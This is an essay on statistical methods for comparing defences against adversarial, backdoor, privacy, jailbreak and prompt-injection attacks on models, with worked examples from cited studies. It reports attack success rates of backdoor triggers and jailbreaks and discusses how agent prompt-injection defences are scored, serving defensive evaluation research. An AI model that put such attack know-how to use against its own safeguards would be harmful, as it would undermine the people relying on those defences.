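One or two unusual scores can decide the ranking, whichever kind of mean a tester uses. Such a score can come from a serious weakness in the defence or from a broken attack. The tester should find out what produced it before switching to a median, which hardly reflects unusual scores of either kind.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) contains a case where the median is right only by luck. The study attacks six undefended models that classify bubbles on scanned ballots as marked or blank. At the largest perturbation limit it tests, the attacker can give every pixel any value, so every model's true robust accuracy is 0%, but a standard attack made some models look robust. Models trained only on clearly filled or empty bubbles scored 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 50% and 100%, so the median was correct. When the training data also included ambiguous marks, the scores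 were 0%, 0%, 0%, 45%, 50% and 64%, with a median of about 23%. Repairing the attack brought all twelve scores to 0%.

Unusual scores have four main causes, and each needs a different response.

| Cause | Usual sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Real weakness | The attack succeeds, clean accuracy is normal and the result survives a rerun | Keep the score and report it first |
| Failed or misconfigured attack | The attack also fails on an undefended model, or does worse when it has more freedom | Fix the attack and rerun it |
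| Ruined normal performance | Attack success is low, but so is clean accuracy | Report both scores, or exclude the setting by a rule fixed beforehand |
| Faulty measure of success | Two ways of scoring the same outputs disagree widely | Score the outputs again with a better measure |

A real weakness makes a defence look bad, a failed attack or ruined model performance makes it look good, and a faulty measure can do either. Researchers have more reason to recheck a bad score for their own defence than a good one, so suspiciously good scores are more likely to be published than suspiciously bad ones.

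### A median of zero with one attack at 92%

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) compares its own backdoor defence with ten others. It tests one of these, ESTI, against ten attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. ESTI cut attack success to 0% for seven of them, so the median success rate is 0%. The mean is 11.8%, mostly because SIG succeeded 92.3% of the time.

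This looks like a real weakness, because the defended model still had 90.5% clean accuracy and the measure is a simple count of how many marked pictures get the attacker's label. SIG also worked without any defence, but only 64.8% of the time, so the model was more vulnerable with ESTI than without it. An attacker who knows this will use SIG, and a report on ESTI should start with that result.

The tester should still repeat the run with other seeds. Abad and colleagues ran each defence in their review ten times against one attack in one setting. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half. If ESTI failed against SIG in only three runs out of ten, the weakness would still be real, because a company that trains one model would have a 30% chance of getting a vulnerable one. The tester could also ask ESTI's developers to check how it was set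 up, since the results come from the makers of a rival defence.

A defence's failure against an easy attack isn't a good reason to suspect the test. Abad and colleagues found that BadNets, one of the oldest and simplest backdoor attacks, still had a 93.8% success rate on CIFAR-100 against the compatibility clustering defence. They warn that a defence that stops hard attacks won't necessarily stop simple ones.

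### Attacks that fail without any defence

The easiest way to catch a failed attack is to run it on an undefended model. The decoy-shortcut study did this on ImageNet-1K with three sizes of vision transformer. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded only 0.19% and 0.15% of the time on the two smaller models without the defence, so the rates of 0.13% and 0.14% with it are not evidence that the defence worked. The same attack succeeded 97% of the time on the largest model, so the fault would have been hard to guess from the attack's name or settings.

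When the researchers raised the poisoned share to 10% and reran the attack, it succeeded about 98% of the time on the two undefended models and less than 1% of the time with the defence. The defence did work, but the first pair of scores was not evidence of that.

### Gradient masking

Some attacks fail because of gradient masking, in which the model has no useful gradient for the attack to follow, even though there are still changes to the input that would fool it.

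Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which the design of a defence can cause this. The defence may include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding, add randomness that makes the gradient on one run a poor guide to the next, or pass the picture through so many computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. They studied nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on these effects. They broke six of those completely and one partly. A more recent case is Ensemble Everything Everywhere, whose accuracy fell from 62% to 11% under better attacks.

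The ballot models show that gradient masking can happen without any defence. For one picture of a marked bubble, a model's output scores were 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "blank". To turn these into probabilities, the software raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. The probability of "blank" is then about *e*^(−97.8), or 3 × 10^(−43), which the software rounds to zero. For the usual loss function, the gradient with respect to the two scores is the predicted probabilities minus the right answer:

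(1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0)

On one ResNet-20, the gradient was zero at the first step for all 1,000 pictures tested.

The difference of logits ratio used in AutoAttack avoids the problem, but it needs the third-highest score, and these models have only two labels. The researchers therefore used only the numerator, which is the difference between the scores for the right and wrong labels. Here are the results for the ResNet-20 also trained on ambiguous marks.

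| Limit on the change to each pixel | Robust accuracy, usual loss | Robust accuracy, changed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 64.4% | 0% |

The middle column has two of the five signs of masking that Athalye and colleagues list:

- A larger limit doesn't make the attack more successful.
- Some pictures survive even when there is effectively no limit.
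- An attack that takes one step beats an attack that takes many.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.
- Random changes fool the model on pictures where the gradient attack failed.

For the last check, Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image. They also recommend comparing attacks image by image, because a gradient attack can have the higher overall success rate and still fail on many images where a gradient-free attack succeeds. The tester should also check that both attacks were run on the same images. In DEEPSEC, unequal image counts made a one-step attack falsely appear to beat its stronger version.

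Researchers can use the same signs to argue that a result is genuine. In *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, adversarial images made on other models had almost no effect, while white-box attacks had a large effect. Gradient masking usually produces the opposite pattern, though the study had not yet run the full AutoAttack.

*Keep It Real* (2025), which tests defences that compress a picture before classifying it, makes the related argument that if an attack breaks a model at large limits, the accuracy left at small limits is more likely to be real. This is reasonable but not reliable. One of the ballot models, a vision transformer called Twins, fell to 0% accuracy at a limit of 8/255 under the usual loss, so the attack seemed to work. At 4/255, the same attack left 24.3% accuracy, but changing the loss reduced it to 1.1%.

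Defences that use randomness should also be tested with the random numbers held fixed. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of DiffPure, a defence that uses an image generator to clean up each picture before classifying it. Its developers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but later researchers measured 16.8% after controlling the randomness, so much of the apparent robustness depended on randomness. A real attacker may not be able to predict or fix the random numbers, and so may not be able to reduce accuracy to 16.8%. To measure robustness against such an attacker, the tester should average the gradient over many random draws and report the result separately.

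### Privacy from a model that no longer works

A defence can also get a good score by damaging the model. With ESTI as the defence, the SIG attack had a success rate of 0% on a PreActResNet-18 and 92.3% on the very similar ResNet-18. This difference doesn't show that the change of architecture fixed the weakness, because clean accuracy on the PreActResNet-18 was only 44.2%, against 93.4% without the defence. In the review by Abad and colleagues, AIBD held attack success on CIFAR-100 to 0.1% or less when at most 1% of the training data was poisoned, but clean accuracy was about 3%.

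Readers often can't check for this. Abad and colleagues found that clean accuracy was reported for only about 48% of the defences published at AI conferences and 39% of those published at security conferences.

One such cell affects the ranking of the three privacy defences that the mean and median put in opposite orders. On CelebA with a ResNet-152, RoLSS had a recognition rate of only 0.046, by far the lowest of its four scores. Torp and colleagues also report that the model's test accuracy was 0.537, against 0.838 without a defence. NegLS and Trap-MID kept 0.805 and 0.848 in the same setting. Leaving this setting out for all three defences changes the mean recognition rates as follows (lower is better):

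| Defence | Mean, all four settings | Mean without CelebA on ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| NegLS | 0.454 | 0.492 |
| RoLSS | 0.471 | 0.613 |
| Trap-MID | 0.477 | 0.526 |

RoLSS drops from second place to last, and is now well behind instead of nearly level. The median doesn't settle the ranking, because without this setting it gives a different order, with Trap-MID first (0.442), RoLSS second (0.506) and NegLS last (0.649).

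A less accurate model usually leaks less, so part of any privacy gain may come from a drop in accuracy rather than from the defence. Torp and colleagues measured this effect by stopping the training of an undefended ResNet-152 early. On FaceScrub, test accuracy fell from 0.958 to 0.917 and the recognition rate from 0.881 to 0.634, a privacy gain of about 25 points for a four-point loss of accuracy. A fairer baseline for a defence that lowers accuracy is therefore an undefended model with about the same accuracy.

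The simplest way to handle a damaged model is to report its clean accuracy beside its privacy score. If the tester needs a single ranking, one option is to set a limit on lost accuracy and exclude any setting where a defence exceeds it. Another is to assume that nobody would deploy the damaged model and give the defence the undefended score in that setting, which is 0.497 here. RoLSS would then have a mean of 0.584 over all four settings and still come last. I expect most deployers to find the second option more natural, since it keeps the other defences' valid results in that setting.

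### When the measure of success is wrong

For language models, even deciding whether an attack succeeded can be difficult. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 harmful requests each, and judged the answers in three ways. The first, keyword matching, counts an answer as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences. The third, which is stricter, uses a language model to check whether the answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

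| Measure | One attack family | Mean of the eight attacks | Mean with the no-attack row included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 96.0% | 68.3% | 62.1% |
| Trained classifier | 62.7% | 20.0% | 17.9% |
| Stricter evaluator | 2.7% | 26.8% | 24.7% |

The attack family in the second column ranks first of the eight under keyword matching and last under the stricter evaluator. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers to these attacks and found that 31 only restated the request. Keyword matching counts such an answer as a success because it contains no refusal, even though it gives the attacker nothing useful.

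A median wouldn't have helped, because the faulty measure inflates most of the scores. Averaged over the three models, the median attack succeeds 66% of the time under keyword matching and about 25% under the stricter evaluator. Two other attacks score 88% and 91% under keyword matching, so the 96.0% looks odd only beside the 2.7%. This is a good reason to score at least a sample of answers in two ways.

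The last column differs because it includes the results for unmodified requests, which succeed less often than most of the attacks and so lower all three means. Unmodified requests are useful as a baseline but don't belong in an average over attacks.

The stricter evaluator isn't necessarily right either. It gave one attack a success rate of 37.3% where the classifier found no successes, so neither consistently reports fewer successes than the other. The language model behind it was also used to help build two of the attacks, including the one it ranked first. The best evidence for the stricter evaluator comes from a separate test, in which Nguyen and colleagues gave one model each unmodified request 100 times. Keyword matching found at least one success for every request, while the stricter evaluator found at least one for 50% of them. A person's informal reading put the figure at about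 42%.

If the tester has saved the answers, fixing the measure doesn't require another attack. People can label a sample of answers to estimate how often the judge is wrong. Let *p* be the true success rate, *f* the share of failures that the judge counts as successes, and *m* the share of successes that it misses. With one answer per request,

observed rate = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

and therefore

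*p* = (observed rate − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

If the observed rate is 60%, *f* is 40% and *m* is 10%, the true rate is 0.20/0.50, or 40%. If *f* is only 5% and the other figures stay the same, the true rate is about 65%. Since some attacks produce misleading answers far more often than others, the tester needs a labelled sample for each attack.

### Two clusters in a sorted plot

A defence can have several unusual scores that are all genuine. The table shows two more defences from the decoy-shortcut study, ASD and fine-pruning, against the same ten attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The medians are calculated from the published rates.

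| Defence | Attack success rates, sorted (%) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASD | 0.3, 1.1, 1.1, 2.3, 2.4, 3.0, 3.6, 6.9, 92.2, 92.3 | 20.5% | 2.7% |
| Fine-pruning | 0.9, 1.5, 1.9, 6.4, 10.6, 11.7, 19.4, 38.0, 50.4, 65.4 | 20.6% | 11.2% |

Fine-pruning and ASD have almost identical means, but they behave very differently. The tester can see this by plotting each defence's scores from lowest to highest. Fine-pruning's scores climb steadily, while ASD's stay flat up to the eighth score and then jump 85 points at the ninth.

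Eight of the ten attacks on ASD succeeded less than 7% of the time, and the other two succeeded about 92% of the time. Reporting the results this way is more accurate than giving only the mean or the median. The mean is about 20%, which is far from the success rate of any single attack. It depends mostly on how many of the tested attacks were highly successful, and adding another such attack would raise it by several points. The median reflects the eight weaker attacks and would be about the same if the other two had failed.

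The next step is to label the points by attack, dataset and architecture to see what separates the clusters. Narcissus and PCBA, the two attacks that beat ASD, both leave the labels of the poisoned pictures correct. Correct labels can't be the whole explanation, because ASD stopped two other attacks that also keep them. The results also depend on the dataset. On CIFAR-100 with the same architecture, five attacks that stayed below 4% on CIFAR-10 succeeded 2%, 43%, 60%, 77% and 93% of the time. Pooling the two datasets would hide both patterns.

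With only four or five cells, a large gap can easily arise by chance. The gap is more convincing if it coincides with a factor the tester can identify, such as one kind of attack, and appears again in a rerun.

### Dropping cells after seeing the ranking

Every cause except a real weakness can justify changing or removing a score. This gives a tester who already knows the ranking plenty of ways to improve it. With the three privacy defences, leaving out one or two settings is enough to put any of them first (lower means are better):

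| Settings left out | NegLS | RoLSS | Trap-MID | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.454 | 0.471 | 0.477 | NegLS |
| FaceScrub on ResNet-18 | 0.389 | 0.342 | 0.391 | RoLSS |
| CelebA on ResNet-152 | 0.492 | 0.613 | 0.526 | NegLS |
| Both settings with ResNet-152 | 0.658 | 0.682 | 0.589 | Trap-MID |

Even a sensible exclusion rule leaves the tester room to influence which defence comes first. If the tester excludes any setting where one of the three defences loses more than ten points of test accuracy, only CelebA on ResNet-152 is dropped, and NegLS comes first. A five-point limit also excludes FaceScrub on ResNet-152, where RoLSS lost 7.2 points and NegLS lost 5.2, and Trap-MID then comes first. Both limits are defensible, so the tester has to choose one before seeing the privacy scores.

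Unexpected faults will still turn up after the ranking is known. The tester should then check every defence's results for the same fault, including defences that the correction would hurt, and report the ranking both with and without the correction. Bad luck in a single run is not such a fault. If testers rerun only the cells where their own defence did badly and keep the better scores, that defence's average will rise even if nothing was wrong with the original runs.

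## Publishing a comparison that others can check

If a paper gives only a mean and a median, readers can't tell whether the tester followed a sensible rule for excluding cells or changed the rule after seeing the ranking. They also can't tell how much either figure would change if somebody repeated the work. To check both, they need the individual results, the choices that produced the headline number, and the uncertainty in that number.

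### Why 27 cells are not 27 trials

The number of cells in a table is a poor guide to how much information it holds. Smith and colleagues ran three versions of an attack on 13 kinds of model, with two datasets and two architectures, giving 156 conditions. But each kind of model appears in only four combinations of dataset and architecture, and both datasets contain photographs of faces. If something about FaceScrub makes its faces easy to reconstruct, it affects 78 of the 156 results.

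Statisticians have a formula for how much information such overlaps cost. If *N* results fall into groups of *m*, and *r* is the correlation between results in the same group, then

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) · *r*

effective number of results = *N* / design effect

Suppose a defence has 27 cells, nine on each of three datasets, and the correlation within a dataset is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.5, or 5, so the 27 cells hold about as much information as 5.4 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, they would hold only as much as three. The formula accounts only for grouping by dataset, but cells also share attacks and architectures, so the effective number could be even lower.

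When the tester compares two defences, *r* is the correlation between the differences in their scores. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) shows how much this correlation can matter on a language-model exam with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The models in fourth and fifth place were 6.6 points apart. If the questions were independent, 432 of them would be enough to detect a gap that size reliably. But the gap came mostly from a few subjects, which gave a design effect of 31.5 and raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the exam contains. Accounting for subjects also raised the number of neighbouring pairs too close to separate among the top ten models from four to six, out of nine. Other ways of grouping the questions gave between five and nine, so the result also depends on the grouping the tester chooses.

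Grouping doesn't always change the conclusion. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares four language models using 1,200 pairs of research proposals, in 200 groups of six pairs. Allowing for the groups made the confidence intervals 11% to 27% wider, but the models kept the same order in all 10,000 repetitions of the calculation.

Attack tests usually have groups too, because testers write several attacks for each task. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (*Beyond Instruction Override*, 2026) tested defences for language-model agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with tools such as email. They ran 1,433 attacks on each of five models, but the attacks came from only 90 cases, each with its own task and harmful outcome. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 17.0% of the 7,165 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 16.1% to 17.9%. Zhang and colleagues allowed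 for the shared cases and got 13.3% to 21.1%, which is over four times as wide. By that measure, the 7,165 runs give about as much information as 360 independent ones.

### Resampling settings with both defences together

They calculated this interval with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a summary might vary by drawing new samples from the results already collected. To compare two defences across settings, the tester can use a paired version:

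1. Find each defence's score under its worst attack in every setting.
2. Draw settings at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original table. Some settings will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Take both defences' scores for every setting drawn.
4. Recalculate the whole summary for each defence, such as the mean over settings, and subtract one from the other.
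5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 10,000 times and sort the differences. The values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% are the ends of a 95% interval.

The NegLS and Trap-MID results from Torp and colleagues are few enough to work through in full. They cover four settings and a single attack, so step 1 is already done. Subtracting Trap-MID's recognition rate from NegLS's gives −0.241, −0.086, +0.010 and +0.225. The mean is −0.023, slightly in favour of NegLS. One possible draw contains the first setting twice and the third and fourth once each, for a mean of −0.062. There are only 4⁴, or 256, equally likely draws, so no random numbers are needed. The 95% interval runs from −0.178 to +0.147, so the data don't show which defence is better.

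Step 3 makes the bootstrap paired. Drawing settings separately for each defence would bring back the differences between easy and hard settings that subtraction cancels. In *MedSNIP* (2026), a study of medical fact-checking, pairing tended to narrow the intervals for this reason.

Zhang and colleagues used the same 10,000 draws for every defence, so the differences between defences are paired. Readers need an interval for the difference itself, as two of the seven defences show.

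| Defence | Attack success | 95% interval | Change from no defence, in points | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 13.3% to 21.1% | – | – |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% | 12.0% to 19.4% | −1.4 | −2.3 to −0.6 |
| Progent | 15.4% | 11.5% to 19.6% | −1.6 | −4.0 to +0.6 |

All three intervals for attack success overlap almost completely, so a reader who saw only those would conclude that neither defence had a detectable effect. But the paired interval for Spotlighting excludes zero, although the benefit is small. Progent has a slightly larger average benefit, but its paired interval includes zero.

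The results for the study's three simulated workplaces explain the difference. Spotlighting lowered attack success by 0.8 to 2.0 points in each. Progent lowered it by 8.4 points in one but raised it by 1.7 and 0.9 points in the other two.

The more defences are compared, the more likely it is that some will appear to differ by chance. Seven defences form 21 pairs, and if all seven were equally good, about one of the 95% intervals for their differences would still exclude zero. The tester can name the few comparisons that matter before seeing the results, or use wider intervals. Dividing the 5% error rate among 21 pairs gives 99.8% intervals.

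### What to resample

An interval covers only the kind of variation that the tester resampled. Resampling settings shows how much the result might change with other, similar settings. Resampling them is unnecessary if the claim is only about the settings in the table. Kotawala similarly points out that the gap between two models on a set of exam questions is a fixed quantity unless the questions stand for a wider population. A survey of three named datasets and four named architectures therefore has uncertainty from its training seeds and test inputs, but not from its choice of settings.

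To estimate variation across seeds, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified bootstrap. If a defence has ten training runs in each of nine settings, the tester keeps all nine settings and draws ten runs with replacement from each. The resulting interval shows how much the summary might change if somebody retrained the models. In their tests on games, these intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. An interval from four settings is probably too narrow as well. To cover variation across both settings and seeds, the tester can draw settings first and then runs within each setting drawn.

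When resampling test inputs, the tester should keep everything from the same source together. *MemForm* (2026), another study of attacks on agents, resamples whole test cases because several questions can come from one case. A tester who resamples pictures should keep every attack's result with its picture and find the strongest attack again in each new sample, because it may not be the same one.

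Researchers should not resample the attacks themselves when their claim concerns the worst one, because resampling treats attacks as random draws from a population, whereas an attacker picks the best available. For the defence with robust accuracies of 70%, 65%, 60%, 55% and 10% against five attacks, a random sample of five attacks, drawn with replacement, would omit the strongest attack (4/5)⁵, or 33%, of the time. The 95% interval for the lowest score would run from 10% to 60%. It would include nothing below the measured 10%, even though the main danger is that a stronger attack exists and the true figure is lower.

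Resampling the attacks makes sense only if they are a sample, such as a random selection from a company's logs, and the claim is about average losses. For a claim about the worst case, the tester should instead describe how thoroughly they searched. Nugent and Deng can't tell whether their search has found a model's largest error, so they apply the same search to every model, repeat it for several training seeds, and limit their claims to the worst error it finds.

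A bootstrap also can't produce failures that didn't occur in the test. In *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026), one of the six models had no successful attacks under either of the two conditions compared. Every resample therefore gave a difference of exactly zero, and the paper doesn't treat the resulting interval as informative. If an attack fails on all of 100 independent inputs, a true success rate of 3% is still plausible, since an attack with that rate would fail on all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰).

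None of these intervals accounts for the error from weak attacks. Resampling the original results for NegLS could not have shown how much worse it would do once Smith and colleagues adapted their attack.

### Intervals for a median over four settings

Using the median makes these intervals wider. Across the four settings, Trap-MID's median recognition rate is 0.073 lower than NegLS's. The 95% interval for this difference, calculated from all 256 draws, is −0.241 to +0.225, compared with −0.178 to +0.147 for the difference in means.

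The ends of the median's interval are exactly the differences in the first and fourth settings. If a draw contains one setting three or four times, both middle scores come from that setting, so the medians depend only on that setting. This happens for each setting in 13 of the 256 draws, or 5.1%. A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it extends to the two most extreme settings.

The interval for a single defence's median is just as crude. With three settings, it always runs from the lowest score to the highest. With nine, it runs from the second-lowest to the second-highest, and the five scores in between don't affect it as long as they stay between those two. Rerunning one setting can therefore leave the interval unchanged or move one end a long way.

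Agarwal and colleagues argue for the interquartile mean partly because more training runs help less than one might expect. With only four settings, printing the four paired differences is more informative than any interval around their median.

### Any method, almost any rank

Bootstrap intervals also leave out the uncertainty that comes from the tester's own choices. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured how much such choices can change a ranking. They took an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive, tested on 18 datasets, and varied four choices:

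| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | All 18, or one of eight groups of 8 to 10 with, for example, many or few patients | 9 |
| Measure | How accurate the predicted probabilities are, or how well they put patients in order of risk | 2 |
| Missing results | Four rules for filling them in | 4 |
| Summary over datasets | Mean, median, average rank or number of first places | 4 |

This makes 9 × 2 × 4 × 4, or 288, rankings of the same 13 methods. Eight methods came first in at least one ranking, and four others reached second. The remaining method, Kaplan-Meier, reached third, even though it uses no information about individual patients and was included only as a baseline. Ten of the 13 also finished last or tied for last at least once.

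Few researchers would try all 288 combinations, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated someone who improves a favourite method's rank one choice at a time, picking the best rule for missing results, then the best summary, then the measure and finally the datasets. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best rank across all 288 combinations, and three more came within one place of it. For 11 of the methods, changing one or two choices was enough.

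The measure and the datasets usually affected the ranking most, but the largest change from any single choice came from replacing the mean with the median. In a further test with randomly selected datasets, the rankings varied more when there were fewer datasets, so studies that compare defences on only two or three may produce unreliable rankings.

These results don't estimate how unstable rankings of defences are. As Nießl and colleagues point out, many of the 13 methods performed almost equally well, and a tiny change can reorder close scores. The tester's choices matter when scores are close, as they are for the three privacy defences, but a defence that keeps 48% robust accuracy under the worst attack will stay ahead of one that keeps 4% however the tester summarises over settings.

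The tester should therefore use the estimand to choose the primary summary before running the comparison, and publish the choice with a date. Some journals accept a study's plan before the results exist, and Nießl and colleagues suggest using this format for method comparisons too. They also suggest hiding the methods' names from whoever analyses the results until the end.

The paper should then show the ranking under other reasonable summaries, so that readers can trust the order more if it stays the same and see which choice decides it if it changes. The table does this for the defences Zhang and colleagues tested. A case counts as broken for a model if at least one attack on that case succeeds. The last column gives the share of tasks the agents completed without an attack. The shares of cases and of tasks are both averages over the five models.

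| Defence | Mean attack success | Cases broken | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 57% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% | 54% | 98.7% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 48% | 74.9% |
| Sandwich | 10.4% | 37% | 98.5% |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | 38% | 78.9% |
| DRIFT-full | 7.0% | 37% | 88.9% |
| DRIFT-iso | 6.6% | 35% | 98.0% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 7% | 13.3% |

DRIFT-iso looks clearly better than Sandwich by mean attack success, but the two are nearly level against an attacker who can try every attack on a case. CaMeL ranks first on both attack measures, but its agents completed only about one task in eight. All the defences except Spotlighting and Sandwich are the researchers' adaptations of published systems, so their results may not apply to the originals.

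Readers also need to know how many attacks per case each result allows. Zhang and colleagues compared one kind of attack, which had at most three versions per case, to all other kinds combined, which had up to 15. Against undefended agents, the first group succeeded in 25% of cases and the second in 54%. When both groups were limited to three attacks per case, the figures were 25% and 33%, so most of the gap came from the number of attempts.

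### Plotting every score

The curve that Agarwal and colleagues recommend for games, called a performance profile, shows a whole set of scores without reducing them to one number. For each level *τ*, the tester calculates

profile(*τ*) = number of scores above *τ* / total number of scores

and plots the result from the lowest possible level to the highest. A higher curve is better if higher scores are better. Readers can recover both the median and the mean from the curve and see how they arose.

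The invented table for defences A and B, with three attacks in three settings, gives the values below.

| Level | A, all nine cells | B, all nine cells | A, worst attack per setting | B, worst attack per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 47% | 67% | 89% | 0% | 67% |
| 65% | 67% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With all nine cells, B's curve is higher at low levels and A's is higher at high levels, which is why the mean favours B and the median favours A. A's curve is flat from 5% to 70% because A has no scores between those values. With only the worst attack in each setting, B's curve is never below A's, so the mean, the median and the lowest score must each favour B or tie.

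Agarwal and colleagues recommend plotting every training run rather than each task's average over runs. If two runs in one setting have robust accuracies of 0% and 80%, their average is 40%, and a profile of averages wouldn't show that one run failed completely. Plotting every run also limits the influence of an outlier. With five runs in each of nine settings, one run can't move the curve by more than 1/45 at any level. To show uncertainty, the tester can calculate the curve for each bootstrap sample and shade the middle 95% of values at each level.

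When profiles cross, as they often do, the tester still needs a summary that fits the estimand. Profiles also don't show which score came from which setting. Two defences can have identical profiles even if one fails only on faces and the other only on traffic signs, so it helps to also plot the paired differences, with each setting labelled.

### A template for writers and readers

The table lists what a comparison of defences should report and the error each item can expose. Readers can use it to check which errors they cannot rule out in a published paper.

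| Item to report | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| Primary summary, and when the tester chose it | The tester tried several summaries and kept the most flattering |
| Threat model | The average mixes attackers with different powers |
| Attack list and budgets, including how the tester adapted each attack | Weak attacks or near-copies pad the average, or one defence faced less effort |
| Full table of cells | A good average hides a setting where the defence fails |
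| Undefended baseline in every setting | The attack never worked, so the defence had nothing to stop |
| Clean accuracy in every setting | The defence looks strong because it ruined the model |
| Worst case over attacks in each setting | Success against weak attacks makes up for failure against a strong one |
| Mean and median over settings | One or two unusual settings decide the ranking |
| Spread over settings and over seeds | The result depends on an easy setting or a lucky training run |
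| Intervals for paired differences, and what the tester resampled | The lead is small enough to be chance |
| Missing runs, with reasons | The average leaves out the settings where the defence couldn't run |
| Per-input logs | Scores come from different inputs, or attacks succeed on different ones and do more damage together |

The logs are the most useful item for readers who want to calculate a summary that the paper didn't report. If the logs record whether each attack succeeded on each input, a reader can calculate the per-input worst case, a paired interval, or the union coverage that Maple and colleagues propose for variants of an attack. Logs for language models can record these results without including the harmful text.

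Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to release their code and the exact trained models they tested. In 2018, three researchers who examined a set of published defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them. Carlini and colleagues say that comparisons with earlier defences should use the lowest accuracy anyone has since found. If a later attack reduced a defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, a new defence should be compared with the 80% result.

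Carlini and colleagues in security, Agarwal and colleagues in reinforcement learning and Nießl and colleagues in statistics all want researchers to release enough for others to redo the analysis, and all distrust a single overall number. Researchers agree less about significance tests. Agarwal and colleagues advise against them because the tests reduce a result to yes or no, while Nugent and Deng use one to compare training methods. An interval for the difference shows both the size of the effect and its uncertainty.

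Carlini and colleagues warn against printing a huge table of similar attacks that nobody adapted to the defence, and prefer a shorter one with varied, carefully tuned attacks. The full table can still be published in an appendix or a data file. They also warn against following their own checklist blindly, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences known when they wrote it did not meet them all.

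Most of the template takes almost no extra resources once the tests are finished. The bootstrap, the profiles and the alternative summaries reuse existing scores, and saving the logs takes only storage. Extra training runs take much more computing time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time, so it would be unreasonable to require 50 or 100 runs from every research group. Fewer runs are acceptable if the paper reports the number of runs and the interval, however wide.

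When money is short, researchers should usually adapt the attacks to each defence before adding more seeds. Better attacks can lower a defence's measured accuracy by tens of percentage points, while new seeds changed it by less than a point in several studies of adversarial training. Backdoor defences are an exception, because their results often vary widely between runs. A single run of an attack can also be misleading, as in DEEPSEC, where the results of a one-step attack varied widely between runs.

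For claims about settings in general, a new dataset usually adds more information than a new architecture. Suppose a study tests three architectures on each of three datasets, and results on the same dataset have a correlation of 0.5. By the design-effect formula, the nine settings provide as much information as 4.5 independent ones. Testing a fourth architecture on all three datasets raises that figure only to 4.8, while testing the original three architectures on a fourth dataset raises it to 6, even though each option adds three settings.
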